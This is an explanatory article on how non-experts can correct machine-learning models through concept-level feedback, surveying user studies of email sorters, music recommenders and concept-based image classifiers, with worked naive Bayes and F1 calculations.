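# Steering models through concept-level feedback from non-experts

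## The question and the terms it needs

Concept-level feedback corrects a machine-learning model by specifying which words, image features or named concepts should count in its predictions. It suits people who cannot read a model's code or parameters (the numbers it learns from data) but may well recognise a bad reason for a prediction. Whether they can steer a model this way depends on much more than the quality of their feedback. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers (programs that sort things into categories), not the language models now in wide use.

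Suppose an email program sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It puts a message about baseball under hockey, and its display shows that the word "team" led to that choice. The user can move the message to the baseball folder, which gives the program one more correct example to learn from. Or she can tell the program that "team" should not count, since both sports have teams. The first correction is instance labelling, which means giving the correct answer for a whole example. The second is concept-level feedback, which means saying which words, features or concepts should count.

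Relabelling a message and deleting a word affect the program differently. Suppose it has learned from five messages about each sport, and "team" occurs in four of the hockey messages and one of the baseball messages. Naive Bayes, the simple statistical method behind most of the early studies, multiplies the evidence from each word. Leaving out the small adjustments that real systems make, "team" favours hockey by 4/5 to 1/5, or four to one. Relabelling the misfiled message adds a sixth baseball example that contains the word, so the ratio falls to 4/5 to 2/6, or 2.4 to one, which still favours hockey. The new label also shifts every other word in that message towards baseball, whether or not it contributed to the mistake. Deleting "team" removes its influence at once and leaves the other words unchanged.

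Labels are also ambiguous. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob in the sports folder if it mentions hockey and in the project folder if it concerns their work. When she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, she has to hope that the program learns from the topic, not the sender. More examples would resolve the ambiguity, but she does not have enough mail from Bob, and the hockey season may be over by the time she does.

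Concept-level feedback carries a risk of its own. If Alice is wrong about a word, her mistake affects every message that contains it.

### From a correction to a changed model

Five steps lie between the misfiled message and a better program, and a failure at any of them can waste the correction:

1. The system shows what it used to reach a prediction.
2. The person forms a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do.
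3. The person gives feedback.
4. The system absorbs the feedback.
5. The system's behaviour changes as the person meant, or it does not.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, distinguishes four kinds of explanation a system can show: highlighted parts of the input (words, pixels), named concepts, similar training examples, and rules that summarise the whole model. Each leaves something out, and people can hardly correct what they don't see. For example, a display of the ten most telling words out of 10,000 is easy to read but hides the other 9,990. Kulesza and colleagues therefore ask designers to make explanations truthful and complete without overwhelming the reader, although these goals conflict.

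The mental model need not be deep. According to Teso and colleagues, people can often interact well with a system if they know what it will do, even if they don't know how it does it. But a person with no mental model can only guess which word to delete.

Giving feedback and absorbing it are separate steps. A system can absorb feedback by writing it into its parameters, by altering its training data, or by retraining with a penalty for using whatever the person ruled out. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) recall that they first turned users' keyword advice into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier, and accuracy fell or barely improved. Even correct advice could fail to help, because some of the constraints already held and so changed nothing, and others forced the classifier into poor settings.

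### From interactive machine learning to end-user debugging

For a long time, subject experts worked on models through a machine-learning specialist. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which biochemists met machine-learning practitioners to review a computer's grouping of protein structures. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting.

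Interactive machine learning shortened that cycle to seconds. The term appeared in 2000 in *Interactive machine learning*, a University of Waikato technical report by Ware, Frank and colleagues, but Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) brought it into research on human-computer interaction. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning teach a program to pick out an object in a photograph, such as a hand. The user brushed over some of the hand and some of the background, the program coloured in its guess for the rest of the image, and the user added strokes where the guess was wrong. Users steered the model directly, but because each brushstroke was still a label, they could only mark which pixels belonged to the hand, not explain what made them hand-like.

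A group at Oregon State University then studied what feedback people give when they aren't limited to labels. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students without computer science backgrounds printed emails, each with a predicted folder and the reasons for the prediction, and let them write freely on the paper. The students suggested other words, different weights for words, combinations of words, and sometimes changes to the learning method itself. Amershi and colleagues counted about 500 pieces of feedback in total. The study covers the process only as far as the third step, because the feedback stayed on paper and no model changed in response. It showed that people without technical training have plenty to say about a model's reasons. Little research at the time had gone beyond "right/wrong" judgments, as Stumpf, Rajaram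 and colleagues (2009) noted in *Interacting meaningfully with machine learning systems*.

*Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (Kulesza, Wong and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea of debugging. An email sorter that has adapted to one person's habits is in effect a program, but no programmer wrote it and it has no readable source code. When it goes wrong, only the user is there to fix it. The paper's prototype let users pick from nine "why" questions, such as why a message would not go to a certain folder. It answered some of them with bars showing the weight of each word, which users could drag up or down. Eleven pairs of students without a computer science background tried it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user lowers the weight of "please" by dragging its bar down, but the message's predicted folder stays the same.

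In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) complained that spam filters let users "scold" the algorithm but not tell it why it was wrong, and proposed a two-way exchange of explanations. A 2015 paper turned that proposal into EluciDebug, a working email sorter that let people edit the words it used to classify messages.

### Terms for models and their errors

A feature is any input a model uses to make a prediction, such as whether the word "stanley" occurs in a message. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "beak" or "mentions hockey". In the email sorters the two are almost the same, because every word is a feature that already has a name. In images, a single pixel is a feature but not a concept, and people have no opinion about whether a particular pixel should affect the prediction.

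One way to build concepts into an image classifier is to use a concept bottleneck model, which first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. In one of their models, g rates a knee x-ray on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and f grades the severity of arthritis. In another, g scores 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and f chooses among 200 species.

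The best bottleneck model for birds misclassified 19.9 per cent of test photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as the ordinary one or slightly better. A drawback of bottleneck models is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

With such a model, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that score, and the model then recalculates the arthritis grade. This correction is an intervention. It changes a concept's score for one case but leaves the model unchanged, so the same flaw in the next patient's x-ray can cause the same error. Removal means deleting a feature or concept from the model, such as "team" from the email sorter, which affects every case.

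People usually want to remove something because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The standard example is a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. Teso and colleagues mention watermarks that happen to appear on images of one category. Such a classifier can score very well on ordinary tests because the test images usually come from the same collection and contain the same pattern.

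Average accuracy can therefore hide the problem. In a set of 1,000 bird photographs, 50 might show waterbirds on land. A classifier that labels 30 of those 50 and 940 of the other 950 correctly has an accuracy of 97 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 60 per cent.

Many of the text studies instead report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages put in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in the folder that the program put there). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a program puts 50 messages in the hockey folder, 45 of them correctly, and there are 90 hockey messages in all, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.64. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures than the plain average (0.7 here), so a program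 can't get a high score by filing only the few messages it is most confident about.

### Two kinds of non-expert

A "non-expert" may be someone who knows the task well but has no training in machine learning, or someone who cannot reliably tell whether the model's output is right. A radiologist correcting a bone-spur score belongs to the first group, as does anyone who can tell a hockey message from a baseball message by reading it. The 77 participants in the 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who sorted hockey and baseball messages, had taken at most an introductory programming course.

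Most studies of concept-level feedback test whether people who know the right answer can get it into a model they do not understand.

Even in email, it can be unclear who counts as an expert. Kulesza and colleagues argued in 2010 that only the user a program has learned from can judge whether it is correct. But laboratory participants often work on other people's mail. In the 2008 experiment by Stumpf and colleagues, students sorted messages that employees of the energy company Enron had once filed, and they chose the same folder as the original owner only 64.2 per cent of the time. They could read every message but didn't know what the owner had meant each folder for, so some of their "corrections" must have been wrong by the owner's standard.

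*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, defines non-experts by their inability to judge the task. These people understand what the task is but lack skills or knowledge it requires, so without help they can neither do it reliably nor oversee a model doing it. Lack of time can have much the same effect. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who ask a language model to build a website may be weak supervisors partly because explaining what they want and checking the result take more effort than they can spare.

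Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems in this situation, where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Bowman and colleagues have in mind systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. More of these methods have been proposed than put into practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists keeping oversight reliable when humans make systematic errors as a research frontier, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

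*Comprehension Audits* also quotes an older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, in which the difficulty is that human oversight is limited in amount. If people lack time, concept-level feedback is attractive because deleting one word may replace many labels. If they lack the ability to judge an answer, such feedback helps only where they can still judge a reason for the answer. For example, someone who cannot read an x-ray can still say that a watermark in the corner should not decide the diagnosis, but would not know whether a narrowed joint should count for more than a bone spur.

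## How well people come to understand the model

A user's mental model of a system limits which corrections occur to her. To get an email sorter to stop relying on the word "team", for example, she has to know that the sorter counts words. If she thinks it reads for meaning, she may keep refiling the same kind of message and wonder why nothing changes. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how accurate people's mental models are by asking them to predict what a system will do, explain why, or both.

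### Predictions and reasons

*ConSim* (2025) describes the three usual phases of a prediction test. Participants first read about the task and may also read a summary of how the model works. They then study examples with the model's answers and, in some versions, the reasons for each answer. Finally, they guess the model's answers to new examples. Their score is the share of correct guesses.

People can score well at predicting a model's output by knowing the subject, even if they understand nothing about the model. If a classifier files 90 of 100 news articles correctly, a reader who ignores the explanations and names each article's true topic will match the classifier 90 times. The ten misses are the classifier's own errors, which a user would most want to foresee. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) helps with this problem by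 having participants first classify 20 texts from each of two collections without any explanation, then predict the model's output with one. The models were right on 80 to 90 per cent of those texts, so a careful reader could have scored about that much unaided. Only a gain over the first round would be evidence that the explanation helped.

People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks the waterbird classifier relies on the beak, not the water, will still predict most of its answers. The mistake shows only when they predict its answer for a photo of, say, a duck on a lawn, unless someone asks for their reasons first. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) judged prediction tasks followed by interviews a promising way to study mental models in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA.

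Reasons take more work to score. Researchers have asked people multiple-choice questions about how to achieve a goal with the system. They have also transcribed what people said and marked whether each statement about the system was true.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) used the multiple-choice method to test whether ordinary users can learn how a system reasons. Their system, AuPair, was an internet radio that built stations around an artist the user named. Users could rate a song, say it was too mellow, ask for more garage rock or exclude music from the 1980s. The 62 participants, aged 18 to 35, came from Oregon State University and the surrounding town, and only one had any familiarity with computer science.

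Everyone sat through a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen group of 30 then spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair determined that two artists were similar, what it measured in an audio file, and where its descriptive words came from. The first tutorial was meant to give people a functional mental model, which is enough to operate a system, and the extra lesson a structural one, which covers how and why the system works. Someone who knows how AuPair compares artists can work out, for example, that a distinctive word like "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than a broad one like "oldies".

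The test had six questions, each with a goal (such as hearing more music like the Beatles) and four possible actions. Participants chose an action and reported how many of the others they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. A right answer added that value to the score and a wrong answer subtracted it, so totals could range from −24 to +24. Someone with four right and two wrong answers would score 16 − 8 = 8 if fully confident in all six, but 16 − 2 = 14 if they reported that the two wrong answers were guesses.

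The taught group scored significantly higher on the first day and again on the fifth, after everyone had used AuPair as they liked in between. Fifteen minutes of teaching was therefore enough to make a difference, at least with a human teacher. People learned very little from use alone, since neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. This may be because AuPair gave no reasons for its choices while it played. Even so, the untaught group's confidence in their own account of the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the taught group's went from 5.6 to 5.3.

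### What six weeks of use changed

An earlier field study lasted six weeks rather than five days. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed eight workers in a university's human resources department who knew no programming or machine learning. Screens outside their managers' doors showed a colour between red and green to indicate whether the manager could be interrupted. A statistical model calculated the colour from signals such as typing, mouse movement and talking. In one of the two buildings, the screens also listed up to three signals contributing most at that moment.

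In repeated interviews, the researchers asked what the system sensed, how much each signal mattered and how the system turned the signals into a colour. Answers to the first question improved, mostly because people made fewer wrong guesses. The average number of correct sensors they named barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. People also ruled out some sensors that the system did use. One worker ruled out audio because the display had not changed after she talked in her manager's office.

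Participants' beliefs about how the signals combined hardly changed. Two people imagined a series of if-then rules, and two imagined a ranked list of activities. Three thought the system compared current activity with the manager's usual level, which was close to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office, and assumed that the manager had forgotten to press the key when the colour was wrong. Someone with this belief would often have predicted the colour correctly, since a busy manager would presumably choose red, but would have seen nothing in the software to correct.

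This participant was in the building where the screens listed the signals, and thought the list was the manager's justification for the chosen colour. The list made no detectable difference to anyone else either. With four people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the interviews suggest why the effect might be small. People who learned of a new sensor from the screen had almost always stopped mentioning it a week later. Tullio and colleagues also point out that the screen named inputs without showing how they related to each other or to the system's training data.

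### Soundness and completeness

If a list of inputs is too little, an explanation might also have to describe the process, which could confuse the reader. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) separates two properties of explanations that a designer can vary. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). The display of ten words out of 10,000 mentioned earlier can be perfectly sound but is very incomplete. A simple rule that stands in for all 10,000 may cover every decision but is less sound, because the classifier does not follow it.

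The researchers built a new music recommender for the experiment. It searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's and took artists from their playlists. Then 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, predicted which of those artists' songs the participant would like. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound one showed a single tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one test. The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners, the system's confidence in each choice and a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete showed only five listeners and left out the confidence and the flow chart.

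Seventeen people without a computer science background each received one of four combinations on paper, listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

Three of the four highest scores came from people with the soundest and most complete explanations. People with sound but incomplete explanations did among the worst, and most of the group with medium soundness and medium completeness also scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best, because they thought the fullest explanations would overload people. With four or five participants in each group, this is weak evidence for a ranking, but it does count against the assumption that a short explanation is always the safe choice. Simplifying also reduced trust.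 The three participants who trusted their explanations least had all received the one-test trees, and one of them could not see why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and nothing else.

Some failures appeared in all four groups, which makes them harder to attribute to chance. Every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although everyone had a complete list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. Participants also talked much more about features than about how the system picked songs, and some named a single feature as the whole reason for a choice. Only people with the fullest explanations described the process correctly. Few participants looked at the flow chart much, but half of those who referred to it got the process right, a better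 rate than for any other explanation. The highest score was 8.4.

How an explanation is presented may matter as much as its length. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a later study of how to explain a model's training data, found that full detail presented all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. When people could open the detail step by step, they took in considerably more of it and reported about the same mental load as those who read summaries. They still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable with them, so preference is a poor guide to how much people need to know.

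### Named concepts

Loudness and tempo already have names, but someone has to supply the concepts for an image classifier, and people then have to find them in the picture. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do this in a study of 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The model sorted photographs by scene, and the explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. For "bedroom", one version gave +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table, so a photograph with both would score 2.7 before the other concepts were added.

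Each participant saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The interface turned these marks into scores for four possible scenes, and the participant chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of the concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
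|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

People overlooked more than a quarter of the concepts in an image when the list was shortest and more than two fifths when it was longest. Their prediction accuracy was well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four scenes, but barely above that of people who had only looked at examples. Individual results had standard deviations above 20 percentage points, so the small differences in the prediction column mean little.

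The prediction figures for concepts also measure only how well participants spotted concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated each prediction from the participant's marks, taking the scene with the highest score. They used only photographs for which the correct marks would produce the model's answer, so every wrong prediction came from an error in spotting concepts. The figures don't show whether anyone understood how the weights worked, because the interface added them up.

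The paper is best known for its advice to use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' preferences. In a second task, participants saw how explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts traded simplicity against accuracy, and chose the one they liked best. Of these participants, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. The recognition task did not test 64 concepts. Recognition did not collapse suddenly at any point between 8 and 32 concepts, and the largest drop came between 8 and 16. Judged by recognition alone, the advice would be to use as few concepts as possible. The bird model described earlier has 112 attributes, which is far too many to show at once by either standard.

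A person can also read a concept explanation correctly and still be wrong about the model. To find out which concepts go with a prediction, researchers run the model on a separate collection of photographs whose concepts people have already labelled. The explanation for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when researchers used one collection, but only "plaything" and "road" when they used another with the same model. At least one of these explanations must be unsound, and a lay reader would see nothing on the screen to indicate this.

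Some tools avoid the labelling by having an algorithm find concepts as clusters of similar image patches. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, gave such a tool to ten people who were new to deep learning. Nine were computer science graduate students and the tenth was a data analyst, so the study is at best evidence about technically trained newcomers. They rated the tool as easy to use and noticed real problems, such as tigers mislabelled as "tiger cats" in the image collection. But they got stuck on clusters with no common theme and asked questions the tool could not answer. One asked why the word "police" on a vehicle counted against its being a police van. The study did not test whether anyone could predict the model's behaviour.

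More recent evaluations also often test only whether people recognise concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts and described each concept they recognised in a word or two. Similar descriptions from different people suggest that a concept has a stable meaning, but not that anyone knows how the model uses it. *ConSim* measures prediction, but with a language model in place of a human. Testing this way takes fewer resources, but it doesn't show how well a lay person would do.

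The largest recent test of human prediction gave participants no explanations. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher. They chose social media because its users seldom have technical training. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the concept behind the ranking came readily to mind, it formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it as they would. Accuracy was highest when all three conditions held and close to chance when any of them failed. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a large language model that ranked posts by a familiar idea, but they could fail to predict a simple word count if they did not notice which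 words it counted.

This suggests that people can foresee what a very large model will do if its behaviour follows a concept they share, which is encouraging for concept-level feedback. But people usually want to correct a model when its version of a concept differs from theirs, as when "waterbird" has come to mean "water". The third condition then fails, and their predictions are likely to be at their worst. A weighted sum of dozens of concepts would probably fail the second condition too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a compatible result from a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 25 participants formed better mental models when there were fewer irrelevant features, the model's errors were less random and the boundaries between its answers were simpler.

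### From understanding to control

Three studies scored people's accounts of a working system, but only *Tell Me More?* also let them steer it. The study could not measure accuracy, because only the listener can judge whether a music station suits her. Participants instead rated their satisfaction with the playlists and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort.

The taught group understood the system better than the untaught group but was not significantly more satisfied. Final comprehension scores explained about 2 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. People whose scores rose more between the first day and the fifth tended to find the effort more worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7 per cent of the variation in how worthwhile they found it. The link between improvement and satisfaction was weaker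 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that a better understanding helped people adjust the system. Adjusting the system may also have improved their understanding, since people who experiment more may learn more. Kulesza and colleagues countered that improvement correlated with the number of adjustments only in the taught group (0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). But the lesson on how the system works may have helped people learn from their experiments, which would produce the same pattern. AuPair's small music library also makes the satisfaction ratings harder to interpret, because some listeners wanted songs it did not have.

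The lesson had a clearer effect on people's willingness to try. Twenty-two of the 30 participants who were taught finished the study more confident about tackling unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who were not. Someone who expects to break a system will probably leave it alone, so this confidence may help people control a model even if understanding it helps little.

Later evidence does not make the link much stronger. In the 2013 experiment, people with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with their recommendations. Users of EluciDebug, the 2015 email sorter, came to understand their system better, but they could also edit its words directly, so their results do not isolate the effect of understanding. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants rated how well the explanations helped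 them understand causality, and the ratings differed little between groups. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI*, a 2024 survey of user studies found that results for trust, usability, understanding and performance often conflict. Each therefore needs to be measured separately.

How much understanding a person needs probably depends on the correction. To delete a word or rule out a concept, it may be enough to know that the model uses it. People in these studies learned the model's inputs better than anything else about it, though they kept imagining extra ones. Changing a weight sensibly, or foreseeing what else a deletion will affect, requires some idea of how the inputs combine, which most participants never gained.

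## Editing the words and features a text classifier uses

The earliest prototypes for correcting text classifiers gave people nearly complete control, but many people didn't know where to start. Later systems offered a few words or features at a time, which made editing easier but limited what a correction could achieve.

### Choosing a word and foreseeing the side effects

The email sorter with draggable bars let its users change the weight of every word in their mail. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) analysed the difficulties of the 11 pairs of students who tried it. The students played co-workers at Enron who shared a mailbox. It had five folders, including Bankruptcy and Resumes, with 20 messages in each, and another 50 messages in the inbox. Each pair had 40 minutes to file the inbox messages in a way that would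 also improve the program's later predictions. Working in pairs got the students talking, and the researchers marked each remark that revealed a difficulty.

The average pair ran into 29 difficulties and filed 16 messages. Difficulties were as common at the end of the session as at the start. In their first report on the study, Kulesza and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the difficulties concerned which word or message to change. Another 29 per cent concerned how a change would affect the program's other predictions, or why it had affected them. The students had less trouble finding a general approach (14 per cent) or deciding how far and in which direction to move a bar (13 per cent).

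Choosing a word was hard because the chart listed thousands of them, and changing the weights of many made little or no difference to any prediction. One pair of students considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" but rejected each because it could equally belong in another folder. About a fifth of the time, one difficulty in choosing a word led directly to another. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16 of the 22 students mentioned trouble working out which words were important.

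Side effects were hard to foresee mainly because of what the researchers called the popularity effect. Suppose a pair starts with the Systems folder and files a dozen messages there. The classifier now has a broad sample of Systems mail but only the original 20 messages for the other folders. New mail seldom matches those small samples closely, so the classifier sends most of it to Systems. If the pair then adjusts a word for one of the small folders, the match can become even narrower, and a reasonable correction makes the predictions worse. A few changes sometimes moved dozens of messages into the wrong folder.

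When the students said what would have helped them, 42 per cent of their requests were for concrete advice on which word to change, by how much, and what would happen next. The researchers thought a program could supply part of this by calculating how far a word's weight must move to change a given prediction. But many different changes will put one message in the right folder, and the calculation doesn't show which of them will also sort later messages correctly.

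Pairs who started out less confident in their computer skills also ran into more difficulties relative to how much they talked, although 11 pairs are too few to say how strong the link is. The study couldn't show whether anyone's classifier had improved, because the students were sorting strangers' mail and had no agreed right answers. Kulesza and colleagues point to a follow-up by Wong and colleagues, also from 2011, which used a less subjective task. In that study, people who told the program which words mattered ended up with significantly more accurate classifiers than people who labelled examples.

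### Corrections that did more harm than good

In their 2010 study, Kulesza and colleagues measured improvement by comparing classifiers with and without each person's advice. Their prototype, AutoCoder, helped with a common social science task, marking each passage of a transcript with a category. The categories were seeking information, gaining it, losing it, and none of these. Once a user had marked three passages, AutoCoder predicted the rest.

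To find out what advice people would want to give, the researchers first had nine psychology and human-computer interaction students with no machine learning experience correct marked transcripts on paper. A classifier that only counts single words could not have used much of their reasoning. The students pointed to phrases such as "why does", referred 44 times to relationships between words or passages, and 34 times chose a category by ruling out the others. AutoCoder therefore let users highlight a phrase, or a combination of words in neighbouring passages, as the reason for a category, but it could not use reasoning by elimination.

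Seventy-four students and local residents, again with no experience of machine learning, then each tried two of four versions of the program for about half an hour per version. All four listed the main reasons for each prediction, let the user add new reasons and marked the predictions that changed. Some versions also gave details of the program's logic, such as the words whose absence had affected a prediction and the number of passages each reason could affect. Others added information about its results, with a pie chart of its confidence in each category and a bar comparing how often the user and the program had chosen each one.

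The researchers trained one classifier on each participant's category changes alone and compared it with another that also used the participant's reasons. The reasons helped significantly only in the version that added results but not logic. In that version, F1 rose by 18 per cent on average, though individual changes ranged from a 33 per cent loss to a 204 per cent gain. In the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good, and the average change was not significant.

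The version with both kinds of information did not help, which is odd because it contained everything in the successful one. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that so many displays had confused people. Chance may also have played a part, since only one of the four versions clearly succeeded. The spread of individual outcomes is harder to dismiss, because even with the best display, one person's advice made the classifier a third worse.

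The displays also influenced people's own judgments. One participant followed the pie chart whenever unsure, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A third saw the bar and wanted to teach the computer to use the categories equally, a goal unrelated to the transcript's content.

### EluciDebug

EluciDebug, an email sorter that Kulesza and colleagues built in 2015, addressed both of the main difficulties. To make choosing easier, it started with ten words rather than thousands, picking those that best separated the two folders. In the researchers' tests, raising the number to 50 had not improved F1. Users could add, remove or reweight words. As they typed a word they might add, the program showed how many messages contained it.

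Arrows marked every rise or fall in the program's confidence, and a grey background marked messages whose predicted folder had just changed, so users could see the side effects of their edits. They could undo any number of edits. For soundness and completeness, the explanation beside each message showed both the words in the message and the relative size of the folders, which are the two things naive Bayes takes into account.

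The program had to turn a dragged bar into a change in the model. Naive Bayes estimates how likely a word is in a folder as follows:

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term p, normally 1, adds imaginary occurrences to this count. Without it, a word that never appeared in the hockey folder would have zero probability there, and because the method multiplies probabilities, one such word would rule out hockey for the whole message. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. EluciDebug let users raise p.

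Suppose the classifier uses 50 distinct words, which occur 100 times in the hockey folder, and "stanley" accounts for two of these occurrences. With every p at 1, the word's probability in hockey messages is (1 + 2) / (50 + 100) = 3/150 = 0.020. A user who knows about the Stanley Cup drags the bar up until p for this word is 10. The probability becomes (10 + 2) / (59 + 100) = 12/159 = 0.075. If the word's probability in baseball messages stays at 0.020, one "stanley" favoured neither sport before the change and now favours hockey by about 3.8 to one. Two in the same message favour hockey by about 14 to one.

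Few users would guess that this correction also lowers the hockey probability of each of the other 49 words. The denominator has grown from 150 to 159, so each of those probabilities falls by about 6 per cent. The change is trivial for one word, but a message with 20 occurrences of the other words and no "stanley" loses about two thirds of its odds in favour of hockey.

The effect of a raised p would also shrink as the user labelled more messages. If the folder grew tenfold, "stanley" would occur 20 times among 1,000 counted words. A p of 10 would then give 30/1,059 = 0.028, not much above the 21/1,050 = 0.020 without the adjustment. EluciDebug prevents this by scaling the p values with the counts. The user's p becomes 100 and the sum of all p becomes 590, so the probability stays at 120/1,590 = 0.075. A mistaken adjustment also keeps its influence until the user reverses it.

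### Editing words against labelling messages

Kulesza and colleagues gave their 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, 30 minutes to make the program sort hockey and baseball messages as accurately as possible. The program started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full version of EluciDebug, in which they could edit words and label messages. The other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations.

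| Average per person | Editing and labelling | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words, using labels only | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

On average, the people who could edit words added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times, and they discarded 7.4 of the ten words the program had started with. Their edits raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points per action, compared with 0.16 in the other group. They also rated their version as slightly more helpful and reported no greater workload.

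The F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.77 are for the classifiers people used during the experiment. The labelling group's classifier could use only ten words at a time, although the program chose a new ten after every label. Ordinary text classifiers use most or all of the words they find. When the researchers retrained the classifiers that way after the experiment, the labelling group's classifiers scored higher, at 0.94 to 0.87.

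The retrained classifiers used none of the word edits. An ordinary classifier trained on forty-seven labels scored 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 that the same people had reached by labelling the same messages and also editing words. In this task, editing did little more than make up for the short word list that had made editing manageable.

The case for editing is stronger when labels are scarce. After the same number of actions, the labelling group never did better than the editing group, even with all words included, and it needed almost four times as many labels to do better. Participants had more than a thousand messages to choose from, and hockey and baseball messages are quick to tell apart. But Alice, who wants Bob's hockey mail in her sports folder, has only a handful of messages to label, and she can type "hockey" in a few seconds.

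When people are offered both methods, some neglect labelling. Three people in the editing group labelled nothing. The least active person in the labelling group labelled 56 messages, more than the editing group's average. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that a program with word editing may need to remind its users that labels are useful.

### What users of EluciDebug understood

After the half hour, participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, predicted how a classifier trained on them would sort 12 new ones, and explained why. The researchers scored only the explanations, because participants could guess the right sport by chance. About three quarters of the difference between the groups came from words that had no obvious connection with a sport but happened to occur in the training messages. On these words, the editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the labelling group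 2.8. Part of this gap probably arose because the editing group could see a chart of the important words while answering.

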